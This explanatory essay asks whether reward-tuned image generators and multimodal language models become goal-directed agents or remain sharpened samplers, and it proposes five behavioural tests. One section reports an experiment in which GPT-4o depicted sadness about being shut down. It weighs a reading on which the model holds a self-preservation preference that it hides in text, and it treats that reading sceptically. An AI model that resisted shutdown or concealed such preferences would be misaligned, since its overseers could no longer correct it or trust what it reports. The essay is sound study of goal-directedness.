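| Neither description fits | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | Depends on what changed the function |

The agent view explains the extent of the loss poorly, because sampling methods and ordinary fine-tuning can also remove variety. The reweighting view correctly predicts the direction of the trade-off, but the exact tilted distribution doesn't predict how much variety real runs lose. DRIFT beat GRPO on both reward and variety, and LOOP beat PPO on both. Zhai and colleagues found something similar without training. On the generator SANA-1.6B, a steering method that also required variety reached an average reward of 1.39 with a pairwise distance of 0.591, while the best method that steered by reward alone reached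 1.25 with a distance of 0.046. Much of the collapse in such cases comes from the procedure and isn't necessary for a high score.

Evidence about where variety is lost fits both the agent view and the reweighting view, since a perfect sharpened sampler also favours early canvases that tend to lead to high scores. The SDXL result weakens the agent explanation, because early layouts lost their variety without any training on their consequences. It also counts against exact reweighting, which should not change features that don't affect the score. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes a finding that some directions of variation in a flow model's internal space change the variety of pictures without changing their quality. If tuning also removes variation in those directions, it does more than the reward requires. Liu, Huang and colleagues show tuned pictures of a young woman with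 nearly identical expressions and viewpoints, but it is unknown whether PickScore gives that viewpoint higher scores.

Reversibility is harder to judge, because some ways of restoring variety bring back the base model. Jena and colleagues stored the effects of tuning in a small set of added weights, which a user can scale down or remove. Removing them would restore the original generator even if tuning had turned it into an agent. Their blending method is more informative, because the tuned network still runs the last steps. It completed many different layouts without making them converge on one, so there was no strong attractor in those steps. But a generator can do little to move objects that late, so there could still be an attractor in the early steps.

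In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues added noise to the encoded prompt only after tuning had finished, and saw no noticeable gain in variety. Adding the same kind of noise during tuning did increase variety. These results are equally compatible with a generator that returns to a preferred picture and with a sharpened sampler in which the alternatives have become so rare that a little noise in the prompt doesn't bring them back.

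## Image generation inside reward-trained language models

When someone asks a chatbot for a picture, the request usually goes to a language model already tuned for reward. If reward training turns language models into agents, an agent could influence the picture even when the part that draws it has no goals. Its influence depends on how the developers connect the language model to the image.

### Three ways to connect a language model to a picture

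In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes a prompt and sends it to a separate image model. The image model receives only the prompt, not the conversation, so some of the meaning can get lost. The newsletter Interconnects AI mentions elephants that appeared in pictures after the user had asked for none. Presumably the language model included a phrase like "no elephants" in the prompt, and the image model drew elephants because the word was there.

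Krea 2, an open model with reward tuning in both halves, can work this way. Lee and colleagues tuned its prompt expander on the resulting images, so the expander's reward depended on what a different network did with its words. Unlike a denoising generator, the expander can affect the image only through another trained network. But it writes one caption and stops before any image exists, so it can't detect a failure and try other words within a single request.

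In the second arrangement, called native image generation, the language model produces the image tokens itself. One network uses the same weights to read the conversation, write the reply and generate the picture. A tendency it learns from rewards on its text can therefore spread to its pictures, but won't necessarily.

In the third arrangement, the language model passes its internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing, to a diffusion decoder, which denoises a picture to match them. These states can carry much more information than a caption. In a variant, the language model passes the decoder a rough picture. Interconnects AI reported in 2025 that the best outside guesses were that OpenAI's GPT-4o works this way. On that account, GPT-4o first generates image patches from the top left to the bottom right, and a diffusion model then starts from the result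 instead of from random noise.

The table compares the three. Its entries are inferences from the designs.

| Arrangement | What reaches the part that draws | Does that part have the conversation? | Where a plan could form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image model | A written prompt | No | In the language model's text, and perhaps again in the image model |
| Image tokens from the language model | The network's own activations | Yes | In the text, the image tokens or both |
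| Diffusion decoder | Internal states or a rough picture | Only as far as the states convey it | Mostly before the decoder starts |

### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI introduced native image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says the image generator is embedded deep in the model's architecture and is autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E models, which used diffusion. BGR (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it trained on "the joint distribution of online images and text" and then applied "aggressive post-training". The first phrase is close to janus's definition of a simulator. The second could include the reward training that is supposed to turn a model into an agent, but OpenAI didn't explain what the post-training involved.

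A sample picture in OpenAI's launch announcement is further but weak evidence of how OpenAI built GPT-4o, since somebody asked the model to draw the text in it. The picture shows a whiteboard with notes for a single autoregressive transformer that handles text, pixels and sound, and the notes list a "unified post-training stack" among the advantages. If GPT-4o worked like that, the same reward methods could have shaped its answers and its pictures.

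OpenAI's newer systems for developers look more like the first arrangement. In its documentation, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, decides when to make a picture and calls a separate GPT Image model to do it. The general model also rewrites the user's request. In one example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style". If twenty requests for animals all produced heartwarming pictures, the cause could be a tendency in the language model, as with Krea's prompt expander. OpenAI returns the revised prompt along with the picture, so a researcher can check whether the language model added the style.

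The image model may also do some planning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning, web search and other tool use before the final image. Images 2.6, released in November 2026, gave developers a "complexity" setting, which OpenAI defines as the computation spent on planning the image, independently of rendering quality. Its guide recommends low complexity for small edits and high complexity for dense text or related objects. High is the default but can introduce unwanted changes. These sources do not specify whether the planning consists of written sentences or hidden computation.

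Less information is available about Google. Its Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates an image and can search the web while doing so, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

According to the same article, OpenAI claims that reasoning should make pictures more varied as well as more accurate. This is plausible because Images 2.0 can make up to eight pictures from one prompt in thinking mode, and a model that plans all eight together can make the first fox a woodcut and the second a snapshot. Separate rollouts can't coordinate like this, so a set of eight planned pictures might have a high pairwise distance even if every separate request led to the same first picture. To measure mode collapse in such a system, researchers would have to send the same prompt many times in fresh conversations.

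Neither company seems to have published the details needed to tell how far reward shaped these pictures, such as which reward models it used, whether they scored the picture, the plan or the whole conversation, and whether the score changed the language model, the image model or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has a section on data and training. The company's summary of the Images 2.6 card, on its *Deployment safety* page, lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but not training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million image output tokens for GPT Image 2, but this doesn't help settle the question, because a company can bill by the token whatever the model does internally.

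### One reward for the plan and the picture

*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an example of joint training from open research. The researchers started from Janus-Pro, an open model that can produce both text and image tokens. (Its name has no connection with the writer janus.) Their version first writes a plan for the picture, which they call semantic-level chain of thought. It then generates the image patch by patch, which they treat as a second, token-level chain of thought. Their training method, BiCoT-GRPO, scores the result with several reward models and uses GRPO to improve both stages in the same training step.

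Jiang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over Janus-Pro on T2I-CompBench, which tests prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations, and a 19% improvement on WISE, whose prompts require background knowledge. A written plan could plausibly help with both. For example, a model asked to draw Scotland's national animal can first write "unicorn". But these figures compare the finished system with an untuned model that wrote no plan, so they don't separate the benefit of planning from that of reward tuning.

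The mathematics shows how a picture's score reaches the plan. Let c be the user's prompt, s the written plan and y the sequence of image tokens. The probability of producing both is

p(s, y | c) = p(s | c) · p(y | c, s)

If A is the picture's advantage over the others in its group, the simplest form of the update is

∇J = E[ A · (∇ log p(s | c) + ∇ log p(y | c, s)) ]

The same number multiplies both terms, so training makes a plan more likely only if the images generated from it score well, regardless of how clear or sensible the plan is.

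An invented example shows why the finished pictures don't reveal which stage has changed. Suppose the prompt is "a fox" and the untuned model writes one of two plans equally often. The plan for a close-up in golden light leads to a polished picture 80% of the time, and the plan for a distant shape at dusk leads to one 10% of the time. Polished pictures score 1 and others score 0. Training applies a KL penalty of strength 0.5 to whichever stage it changes.

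| What training changes | Share of close-up plans | Share of polished pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 45% |
| Only the plan | 80% | 66% |
| Only the drawing | 50% | 71% |
| Both | 79% | 86% |

A user who sees only the pictures could not easily tell the second row from the third, because about two-thirds of the foxes in each are polished. Someone who could read the plans would see the difference immediately. In the second row, the plans now specify close-ups, while in the third, the plans are unchanged and the model draws in a glossier style.

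Every row describes an ideal sharpened sampler. Choosing a plan for the pictures it tends to lead to is no more proof of an agent than choosing an early canvas for the same reason. Still, if any part of such a system pursues an outcome, it is most likely the part that writes the plan, and the part that draws may only carry it out. The planner has far more of the knowledge that Hubinger and colleagues thought training might repurpose into an agent, because language models are trained on millions of accounts of people who wanted something, failed and tried another way.

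In the first arrangement, a developer could also replace the image model with another company's and leave the planner unchanged. If the planner had a goal, it would keep that goal, though it might need different words to achieve it. When the two parts are trained jointly with shared weights, as in T2I-R1, they can't be separated so cleanly.

### Seeing the picture and revising it

A system that edits images over several turns isn't isolated during a run, so it lacks one of the features used to argue that image generators aren't agents. In its launch examples for GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the model a picture of a cat, asked it to add a detective hat and a monocle, and then asked it to turn the result into a scene from a video game. The model could use the images and text already in the chat to make each new picture.

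OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claims that the model follows editing instructions more reliably across multiple turns. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), also from OpenAI, promises more control over rounds of editing. Developers can also let the model choose whether to edit an existing picture or make a new one.

This largely removes the objection about observations. The system can observe its finished picture and the user's reaction, and both can affect what it does next. A user who writes "the scarf should be on the otter" has in effect ruled out one way of producing an acceptable picture, and the system can respond by moving the scarf or starting again with a new composition.

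Following a correction still isn't evidence of a goal, because the user asked for it and a model trained to predict conversations about pictures would also tend to produce a corrected picture. The interesting cases are those where the system works towards something the user didn't request. Suppose the user wants a child's crayon drawing and gets a glossy illustration. The user asks for rougher lines and gets them. Two turns later, during an edit to the background, the gloss comes back.

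A habit could produce this too. If each edit has a 20% chance of turning a rough picture glossy and only a 2% chance of turning a glossy one rough, a picture that starts out rough has about a 65% chance of being glossy after five edits, and about 91% in the long run. This doesn't require a stored goal of making pictures glossy, so a return to gloss after a single correction, or a slow drift towards it over many turns, is weak evidence of such a goal.

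OpenAI's warning about high complexity raises the question of why extra planning might bring unwanted changes. They could be clumsy side effects of redoing the layout, in which case they should go in all directions. If they mostly moved pictures towards what reward models score highly, the planning would look more suspicious, though a sharpened sampler could still be responsible.

The effect of training also depends on whether developers score each picture separately or the whole conversation. Scoring pictures separately doesn't directly reward a first draft for the edits it will lead to. Scoring the whole conversation could favour a first picture with an obvious flaw, because the score would depend partly on the user's reaction, and users are pleased when the system fixes the flaw. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have said which they use.

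### GPT-4o's comics about being shut down

The best-known evidence about preferences in native image generation comes from a small experiment with GPT-4o. In *Show, not tell*, an interim research note posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, Tan and eggsyntax asked the model about being shut down. It expressed sadness in 2 of 12 text answers, 9 of 12 images of text and 11 of 12 comics.

The images of text are the most useful part of the design because they consist of words, like the ordinary answers, so drawn faces and panels can't explain the difference. The difference is also unlikely to be luck. If sadness were equally likely in both formats, a gap at least as large as 2 against 9 would occur in about one experiment in 80. The difference between 9 and 11 could easily be chance. Twelve responses per format is still a small sample, from one model and one subject, and somebody has to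 decide whether a given comic counts as sad.

Uneven training is a natural explanation. Developers often train chatbots to talk about themselves calmly, and they may do this much less for pictures. Suppose GPT-4o would have responded sadly 80% of the time in every format before such training. If the training divided the odds of a sad text answer by 20, about 17% of text answers, or 2 in 12, would still be sad. If the training didn't affect pictures, their rate would stay at 80%, between the two results for images.

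The formats may also explain the gap. A comic needs a plot turn or a punchline, and a comic about a robot facing shutdown has an obvious one. An image of text may suggest a handwritten note, and people seldom write notes about their own death in a neutral, informational tone. A commenter under the post tested this idea, and the results suggested that the genre of comics and notes accounts for much of the effect. If so, GPT-4o's pictures reflected genres where sadness is normal rather than greater candor.

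Both explanations can be true, and further controls could separate them. One is a comic script in plain text, which keeps the genre but removes the picture. Another is an image of a printed form, which tests pictures outside that genre. If the script is sad and the form is calm, genre matters more. A calm script and a sad form would favour uneven training.

Someone who holds the agent view can interpret the experiment as follows: reward training gave GPT-4o a preference for staying in operation, further training taught it not to mention this in text, and the pictures reveal it. The experiment has no separate evidence for either training step. This interpretation also assumes that sadness about an outcome is a sign of working against it, but a robot that weeps in the last panel has done nothing to prevent its shutdown. A picture designed to persuade the user to keep the model running would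 be much closer to an action, and the reported counts don't distinguish such pictures from ones that only show sadness.

The reweighting view fits more easily. Stories in which robots fear being switched off are common in the training data, and tuning made them rarer where a reward model was likely to score them low. The sad robot is then a simulacrum, whether it appears in a comic or a story. If this is right, GPT-4o should draw a similar comic about another company's chatbot. If the sadness were much stronger in comics about GPT-4o itself, stock robot stories would be a less complete explanation.

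For those who reject both descriptions, the result shows that a function's output depends on the format requested as well as the subject. This is true, and a useful warning against treating the pictures as confessions. But the view is less convincing here than for a separate image generator, because GPT-4o is a language model, the kind of system for which janus proposed the word "simulator", and it can discuss and draw its shutdown in the same conversation.

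Nobody seems to have published a replication on a newer model. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1, which had given developers access to GPT-4o's image generation, so the original experiment is now harder to repeat. Where a general model rewrites the request for a separate image model, a new version would improve on the original because researchers could read the revised prompt before looking at the comic. If that prompt already includes a tearful robot, the sadness came from the language model rather than the image model.

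## Tests that could tell a goal-directed generator from a sharpened sampler

To tell an agent from a sharpened sampler, a researcher needs to measure how much better a goal predicts a generator's behaviour than a plain mapping does. Two papers define such measures for systems in general, but both report tests only in small grid worlds.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by their goals. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the quantity it optimises. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

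P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over a set of possible goals, and D is the same probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

The test system was a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, they were hundreds of millions to 1 in favour of a device. It still counted as an agent when it took an inefficient route, using 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. But the result depends on which possible agents the observer considers. When the triangle changed its target midway, it counted as an agent only if the set of possible agents included some that switch goals.

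To apply this to denoising, a researcher would treat the prompt and the current canvas as the input and the next canvas as the action. The possible agents would be planners with various goals for the finished picture. The set of devices has to include the sharpened sampler, because otherwise almost any reward-tuned generator would look like an agent, since simpler devices would predict its steps badly. But once the sampler is included, the agents and devices may predict nearly the same steps, and the answer will depend mostly on how plausible the researcher found each candidate beforehand.

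MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead. For a single choice among n options, they imagine choosers that favour options with a high value U and are otherwise as random as possible:

π_b(d) = exp(b·U(d)) / Σ exp(b·U(d′))

The number b sets how strongly the chooser favours high values. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is then

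MEG = the maximum over b of E[log π_b(d) − log(1/n)]

where E averages over the choices the system really makes. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best-matching chooser has a b of about 0.69 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the terms and replaces U with a value that looks ahead to later rewards.

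Pure chance is a poor baseline for pictures because random pixels make static, so even a base model would look strongly directed towards anything that distinguishes photographs from static. Using the base model as the baseline fixes this, but the choosers then become p(x)·exp(b·r(x))/Z, which is the tilted distribution with b = 1/β. The baker generator from the earlier worked example, tilted with β = 0.2, would score about 1.42 with this baseline, although it is a sharpened sampler by construction. The revised measure therefore shows how strongly a score shapes the pictures, whether or not the generator pursues that score.

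The choice of target is also a problem. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the researcher allows enough possible goals, and that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. A picture is likewise the generator's own output, so the researcher would have to fix the target in advance, for instance as the number of giraffes or the developers' score. The calculation would also take a lot of computation, since a canvas contains many thousands of values and changes at every step. Sorting finished pictures into a few kinds makes it manageable but discards the steps that produced each one.

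MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict behaviour in familiar conditions. The first of the five tests below examines undisturbed output, and the other four interfere with it.

| Test | A sharpened sampler should | An agent should | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit | Match the reweighted base model | Depart from it where the usual routes fail | Run on image generators |
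| 2. Perturbation | Restore the rewarded feature at a predictable rate | Restore it more often, by new routes | Proposal, with a related experiment |
| 3. Blocked means | Keep the other features in their old proportions | Use a substitute more than before | Proposal |
| 4. Conflict | Favour the feature only as far as the score does | Satisfy the prompt and the scorer by unusual means | Proposal, with a related result |
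| 5. Several turns | Repeat sacrifices that training rewarded | Make sacrifices under unfamiliar rules | Proposal |

These predictions are inferences. The view that neither description fits implies no definite result for any of the tests, but it would become harder to defend if we could repeatedly use a goal to predict results that nobody had expected from a simple mapping.

### Test 1: fit with the reweighted base model

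A researcher generates many pictures per prompt with both the original and tuned models, scores them with the reward model used in tuning, and checks whether the tilted distribution reproduces the tuned model's output. If the score is pass or fail, the formula implies that tuning multiplies the odds of a pass by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every prompt.

The other comparison is best-of-N sampling, in which the base model makes N pictures and a picker keeps the best. Any goal in this procedure belongs to the picker. In the invented figures below, the factor is 9, and the picker always picks a correct picture if there is one.

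| Invented prompt | Base model | Odds multiplied by 9 | Best of 8 | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples | 50% | 90% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Five apples | 10% | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| A green apple left of a pink bowl | 1% | 8% | 8% | 60% |

The first two prompts fit the formula, although even a perfect fit would not rule out an agent. On the third, the tuned model passes far more often than the formula predicts, and the base model would need about 92 tries to do as well. Reweighting by a single factor therefore doesn't explain the third result. This doesn't show that the tuned model has a goal, because it may have learned from other prompts how to place one object beside another.

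Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO version, using 398 prompts that were not in the tuning data. Tuning multiplied the odds of a correct picture by about six on average. The factor varied widely between prompts and was larger where the base model was weak. 69% of the variation could not be explained by sampling noise. Applying a single factor to every prompt gave a prediction that 61.5% of the tuned model's pictures would be correct, but 68.0% were. In simulations, the way Bhatnagar estimated the factor accounted for only 1.7 points of that gap.

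The tuned model's pictures for a prompt were also more alike, even among correct ones. Exact reweighting by a pass-or-fail score would leave the mix of correct pictures unchanged. Bhatnagar notes that real tuning meets the formula's conditions only roughly, so the results count against only the simplest version of reweighting.

Measured in base-model samples, the average gain looks modest. With a perfect picker, 7.5 base pictures were worth one tuned picture, according to two automatic judges that both had to approve a picture. The average hides a large difference between prompts. Where the prompt did not specify a position, a person looking through three base pictures found a correct one about as often as a single tuned picture was correct. Where it asked for one object to the left of another, for example, a person found a correct picture among eight for only 52% of prompts, while one tuned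 picture was correct for 92%. (One person judged the base pictures in sequence, which may have favoured the base model.)

In up to 128 tries, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved three that the tuned model did not. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries at the 20 prompts, and it solved ten, so tuning had made a very rare success common on those ten. Most of the others combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. Nobody knows whether the base model's success rate on them is zero or just too small to detect. *DiffExp* points out that reward tuning depends on which samples turn up during training, so the tuned model's skill on the laptop prompt probably grew from successes on easier prompts.

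Searching over the starting noise did not match the tuned model's accuracy. Bhatnagar generated 16 pictures per prompt in four rounds, drawing each new noise near the one that had produced the best picture so far. This search was correct on 60.6% of prompts, compared with 58.8% for ordinary best-of-16 with the same picker, a difference that could be due to chance. A single picture from the tuned model was correct on about 68%. The picker, a vision-language model, limited both methods because it often missed a correct picture among the candidates.

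The result can also depend on who or what judges the pictures. The best of 16 pictures from the base model trailed a single picture from the tuned model by 5.5 points when people judged, by 10.8 when the judge was an object detector like the one used in tuning, and not at all when it was a vision-language model like the one that picked the best picture. The detector rejected more of the base model's correct pictures, and the vision-language model accepted more of the picker's mistakes. A researcher who used only the detector could report a failure of reweighting about twice as large as people would find, and one who used only the vision-language model could miss the failure.

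Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, had the base and tuned models generate up to 128 pictures and used the evaluation score itself to pick the best one. On GenEval2, a set of harder compositional prompts, the official Flow-GRPO model scored 0.235 to the base model's 0.180 with one picture each, but 0.666 to the base model's 0.685 with 128. Three other tuning methods showed the same reversal. With more pictures, the tuned models' lead in text rendering shrank but remained, and their lead in tests of human preference stayed about the same.

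Their explanation uses quantiles. Let ΔQ(u) be the difference between the tuned and base models' scores at quantile u, where u = 0.5 is the median picture and u near 1 is among the best. The tuned model's lead with N pictures is

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

The expected score of the best picture in a sample weights all quantiles equally when the sample is one picture, but puts half of the weight on the best 0.5% of pictures when the sample is 128. On GenEval2, tuning improved typical pictures and made the rare best ones worse.

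An exact tilt can't produce this reversal if the same score is used for tilting and evaluation. It shifts probability from lower-scoring pictures to higher-scoring ones, so no quantile falls and the lead never becomes negative. Wang and Ying used new prompts and a different scorer, so their result doesn't directly contradict the formula, but it shows how far tuning can depart from it on unfamiliar prompts. The result is also awkward for the agent view, because a generator that pursued correct pictures would have no reason to give up its rare successes, though it might lose them through lack of skill.

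Wang and Ying avoided the reversal by changing the training reward to credit each picture for its contribution to the best of several. Their model still scored higher than the base model at 128 pictures, 0.700 to 0.685.

### The same dispute about language models

Researchers who train language models to reason have argued over a similar question since 2025. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, the base model should catch up with the trained model as k grows.

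*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the sharpening view, concluding that all the reasoning paths of the tuned models it studied were already in the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports this view. Its method draws better answers from an unchanged base model and gets single-answer results on a par with reinforcement learning, in tests that include mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from tuning on very few problems. A single problem contains almost no new knowledge, so the ability was presumably already in the base model.

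*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) checked 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before tuning and right afterwards. The base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from formatting the answers correctly. But over 2,000 more training steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers count as a modest improvement in reasoning.

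The clearest case against mere sharpening is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). On one family of synthetic programming puzzles, the starting model fully solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. After training in stages, the tuned model solved them all. A model with a success rate of up to about 2% could plausibly fail 128 times on a single problem, but chance is an unconvincing explanation for failure across the whole family.

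Surveys of this work take positions between the two sides. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds that about two-thirds of the studies it covers mainly report better single answers, and about a third report that the model could solve more problems given many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that tuning sharpens what the base model already does well and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. Bhatnagar's position prompts fit that description fairly well. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

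But this dispute is about ability, and resolving it would not settle whether tuning turns a generator into an agent, because a system can pursue a goal using only skills it already had.

### Test 2: altering a half-finished picture

Suppose a tuned generator gives nearly every fox it draws soft light from the left. A researcher stops a run partway, repaints the emerging light as a harsh flash, adds the right amount of noise for that step and lets the run continue. As a control, the base model continues from the same altered image. A second, neutral edit, such as moving a rock, shows whether the generator undoes edits in general.

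A sharpened sampler could also restore the soft light, so restoration alone doesn't show a goal. If the base model would finish the altered canvas with soft light 10% of the time, and tuning multiplies the odds by 9, a sharpened sampler would restore it in half of all runs. An agent would have to restore it clearly more often to show a goal. Using a different route, such as surrounding the fox with mist, which softens light from any source, would be even more convincing.

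The test can mislead in both directions. If the altered canvas is unlike anything in the network's training, the response is weak evidence of its usual behaviour. A strong habit can also look like persistence, as it could in janus's edits to text. If the edit comes too late, even an agent could not recover.

Bhatnagar switched between the base and tuned models partway through a run and found that timing matters a great deal for layout. On 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot, 89% of the gain remained when the tuned model took the first eight of 40 steps and the base model took the rest. Only 30% remained when the base model took the first eight and the tuned model took the other 32. This is slight evidence against the tuned model being a generator that finds another way when its first is blocked. But the first 3.5 steps were enough to secure half of the gain, so perhaps there was no other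 way left by the eighth step. A researcher would have to intervene on a feature like position almost at once, while the image is still nearly pure noise, but could edit lighting and finish later.

### Test 3: blocking the usual means

In this test, the researcher makes the usual high-scoring feature unavailable throughout the run and checks whether the generator produces a substitute. If the feature is soft light, for example, the prompt could forbid it, or the researcher could suppress the network's internal feature for it at every step. The weights must stay fixed, because otherwise training could produce the substitute through trial and error, as it did when it led to images of written numbers instead of six turtles.

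A sharpened sampler follows the tilted distribution, so blocking one kind of picture should leave the ratios between the others unchanged. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unblocked generator produces soft light in 80% of its pictures, vivid colour under hard light in 8%, and plain pictures under hard light in 12%. Vivid pictures make up 40% of those without soft light, so a sharpened sampler should produce vivid colour in 40% of its pictures once soft light is blocked. That is five times as often as before, even though the sampler has not looked for a substitute. If the share rose to 80%, it would be higher than the tilted distribution implies, as expected under the agent view.

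That calculation assumes that the block removes soft light and changes nothing else. A new prompt also changes the base model's pictures, so the researcher would have to measure the base model again with that prompt and apply the tilt to the result. Naming a forbidden feature may cause it to appear, as happened when users asked a chatbot to leave out elephants. Suppressing the feature inside the model avoids changing the prompt but may damage other features that share the same activations. A generator that makes worse pictures in general might drift towards vivid colour for reasons unrelated to any goal.

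A negative result would not rule out an agent. An agent that always chose in proportion to exp(r/β) would keep the same ratios as the sampler, and an agent that had learned only one way to score well could not switch to another.

### Test 4: prompts that conflict with the scorer

One test uses prompts for images that the scorer rates poorly, such as an accidental snapshot with a thumb over the lens. The researcher measures how often the tuned generator fails to follow the prompt, and whether it produces images that match the prompt and still score well. For example, given a prompt for a child's crayon drawing, it might produce an elegant photograph of the drawing on a softly lit desk.

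Simple reweighting can produce a model that ignores the prompt fairly often. If the base model returns a glossy picture for 1% of crayon prompts and reweighting multiplies those odds by 50, the tuned model will return one for about a third. An elegant photograph of a crayon drawing would be better evidence of an agent, if it appears more often than reweighting predicts. Base models also make such pictures, because parents photograph their children's drawings.

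The test is more informative if the researcher first checks which images the reward model scores highly for each prompt. Many scorers take the prompt into account, and may give a glossy picture a low score when the prompt says "crayon". An exact tilt would then make gloss rarer on that prompt, and an agent pursuing the score would avoid it too. If a generator added gloss anyway, it would be showing a tendency that had spread from other prompts, which neither an exact tilt nor pursuit of the score explains. Poor prompt-following can look the same, so the base model needs to be competent at the requested style.

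Bhatnagar reports a related case, in which 140 test prompts asked for everyday objects outside the fixed list that the detector used in tuning can recognise. Tuning still raised the share of correct pictures for those prompts from 67% to 93%. A generator that pursued the detector's score would have had little to gain from drawing these objects properly. The improvement is consistent with a general skill at following this kind of prompt, which either a sampler or an agent whose goal is a matching picture could have.

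### Test 5: a worse first picture for a better last one

The last test needs a system that works over several turns, such as a language model that can edit its own pictures. The researcher explains at the start that only the final picture will count and that the second turn has an unusual restriction, such as letting the editor add objects but not move or remove them. The final picture must show twelve books on a shelf, in an order that the user reveals only in the second turn.

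In one test, the system is asked to draw a shelf and told that it will have to add books to the picture in a second turn. An attractive, well-filled shelf would score highly as a first picture but leave no room for the books, whereas a bare shelf would score badly but make the second step possible. In a control condition, the system gets the same request without any mention of a second turn. The evidence is the difference between the two conditions, since a system could draw a bare shelf by chance or because it generally tends to leave empty space.

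A sharpened sampler tuned on separate pictures should fill the shelf in both conditions, but one tuned on whole conversations would prefer dull first pictures that had led to good endings in training. The test therefore needs a restriction that the system did not see in training. If a system adapted to several new restrictions, each requiring a different kind of poor first picture, it would be acting much more like a planner than a collection of rewarded habits.

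Even then, the system may only be following instructions. If the user writes "leave space", a bare shelf is what the user asked for, so the prompt must state the restriction without hinting at the solution. A success would also not show which part of the system had planned. If a language model writes a plan first, researchers will probably find the sacrifice in that plan. They cannot run this test on the image generator alone, because its run ends with the first picture.

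### What internal inspection could add

All five tests measure behaviour, and an agent and a sampler could in principle behave the same way on every prompt and altered canvas a researcher tries. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network. It is entirely reactive when it chooses a move without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights would.

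A generator that steers towards a score should contain a running estimate of how the finished picture will turn out, and that estimate should affect the next step. To test this, a researcher could train a probe to read the expected score from the network's activations at each step, then edit the activations to change that estimate. If the generator stopped adding soft light when the edit raised the estimate to a very high score, and added more when the edit lowered it, the estimate would be helping to steer the generator. The same edit should work across prompts and for more than one rewarded feature, because an effect on soft light alone could come from a mechanism specific to soft light.

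A test would have to edit the estimate as well as find it, as Ding's failed attempts to turn the camera in PixArt-α showed. Even then, a component can be necessary for a behaviour and still be far from the whole mechanism. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a small set of internal features whose removal substantially reduced mathematical accuracy, but adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from tuning.

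Even an ideal sharpened sampler might compute such an estimate during the run and use it to compare possible next steps, instead of relying on tendencies stored in its weights. The sampler and the agent would then be hard to distinguish in principle, leaving the question of how well the comparison works when conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states, and expect that reverse-engineering could identify a system's targets in a way that still holds under such changes. They describe that research as in its infancy and consider behavioural tests more practical for now.
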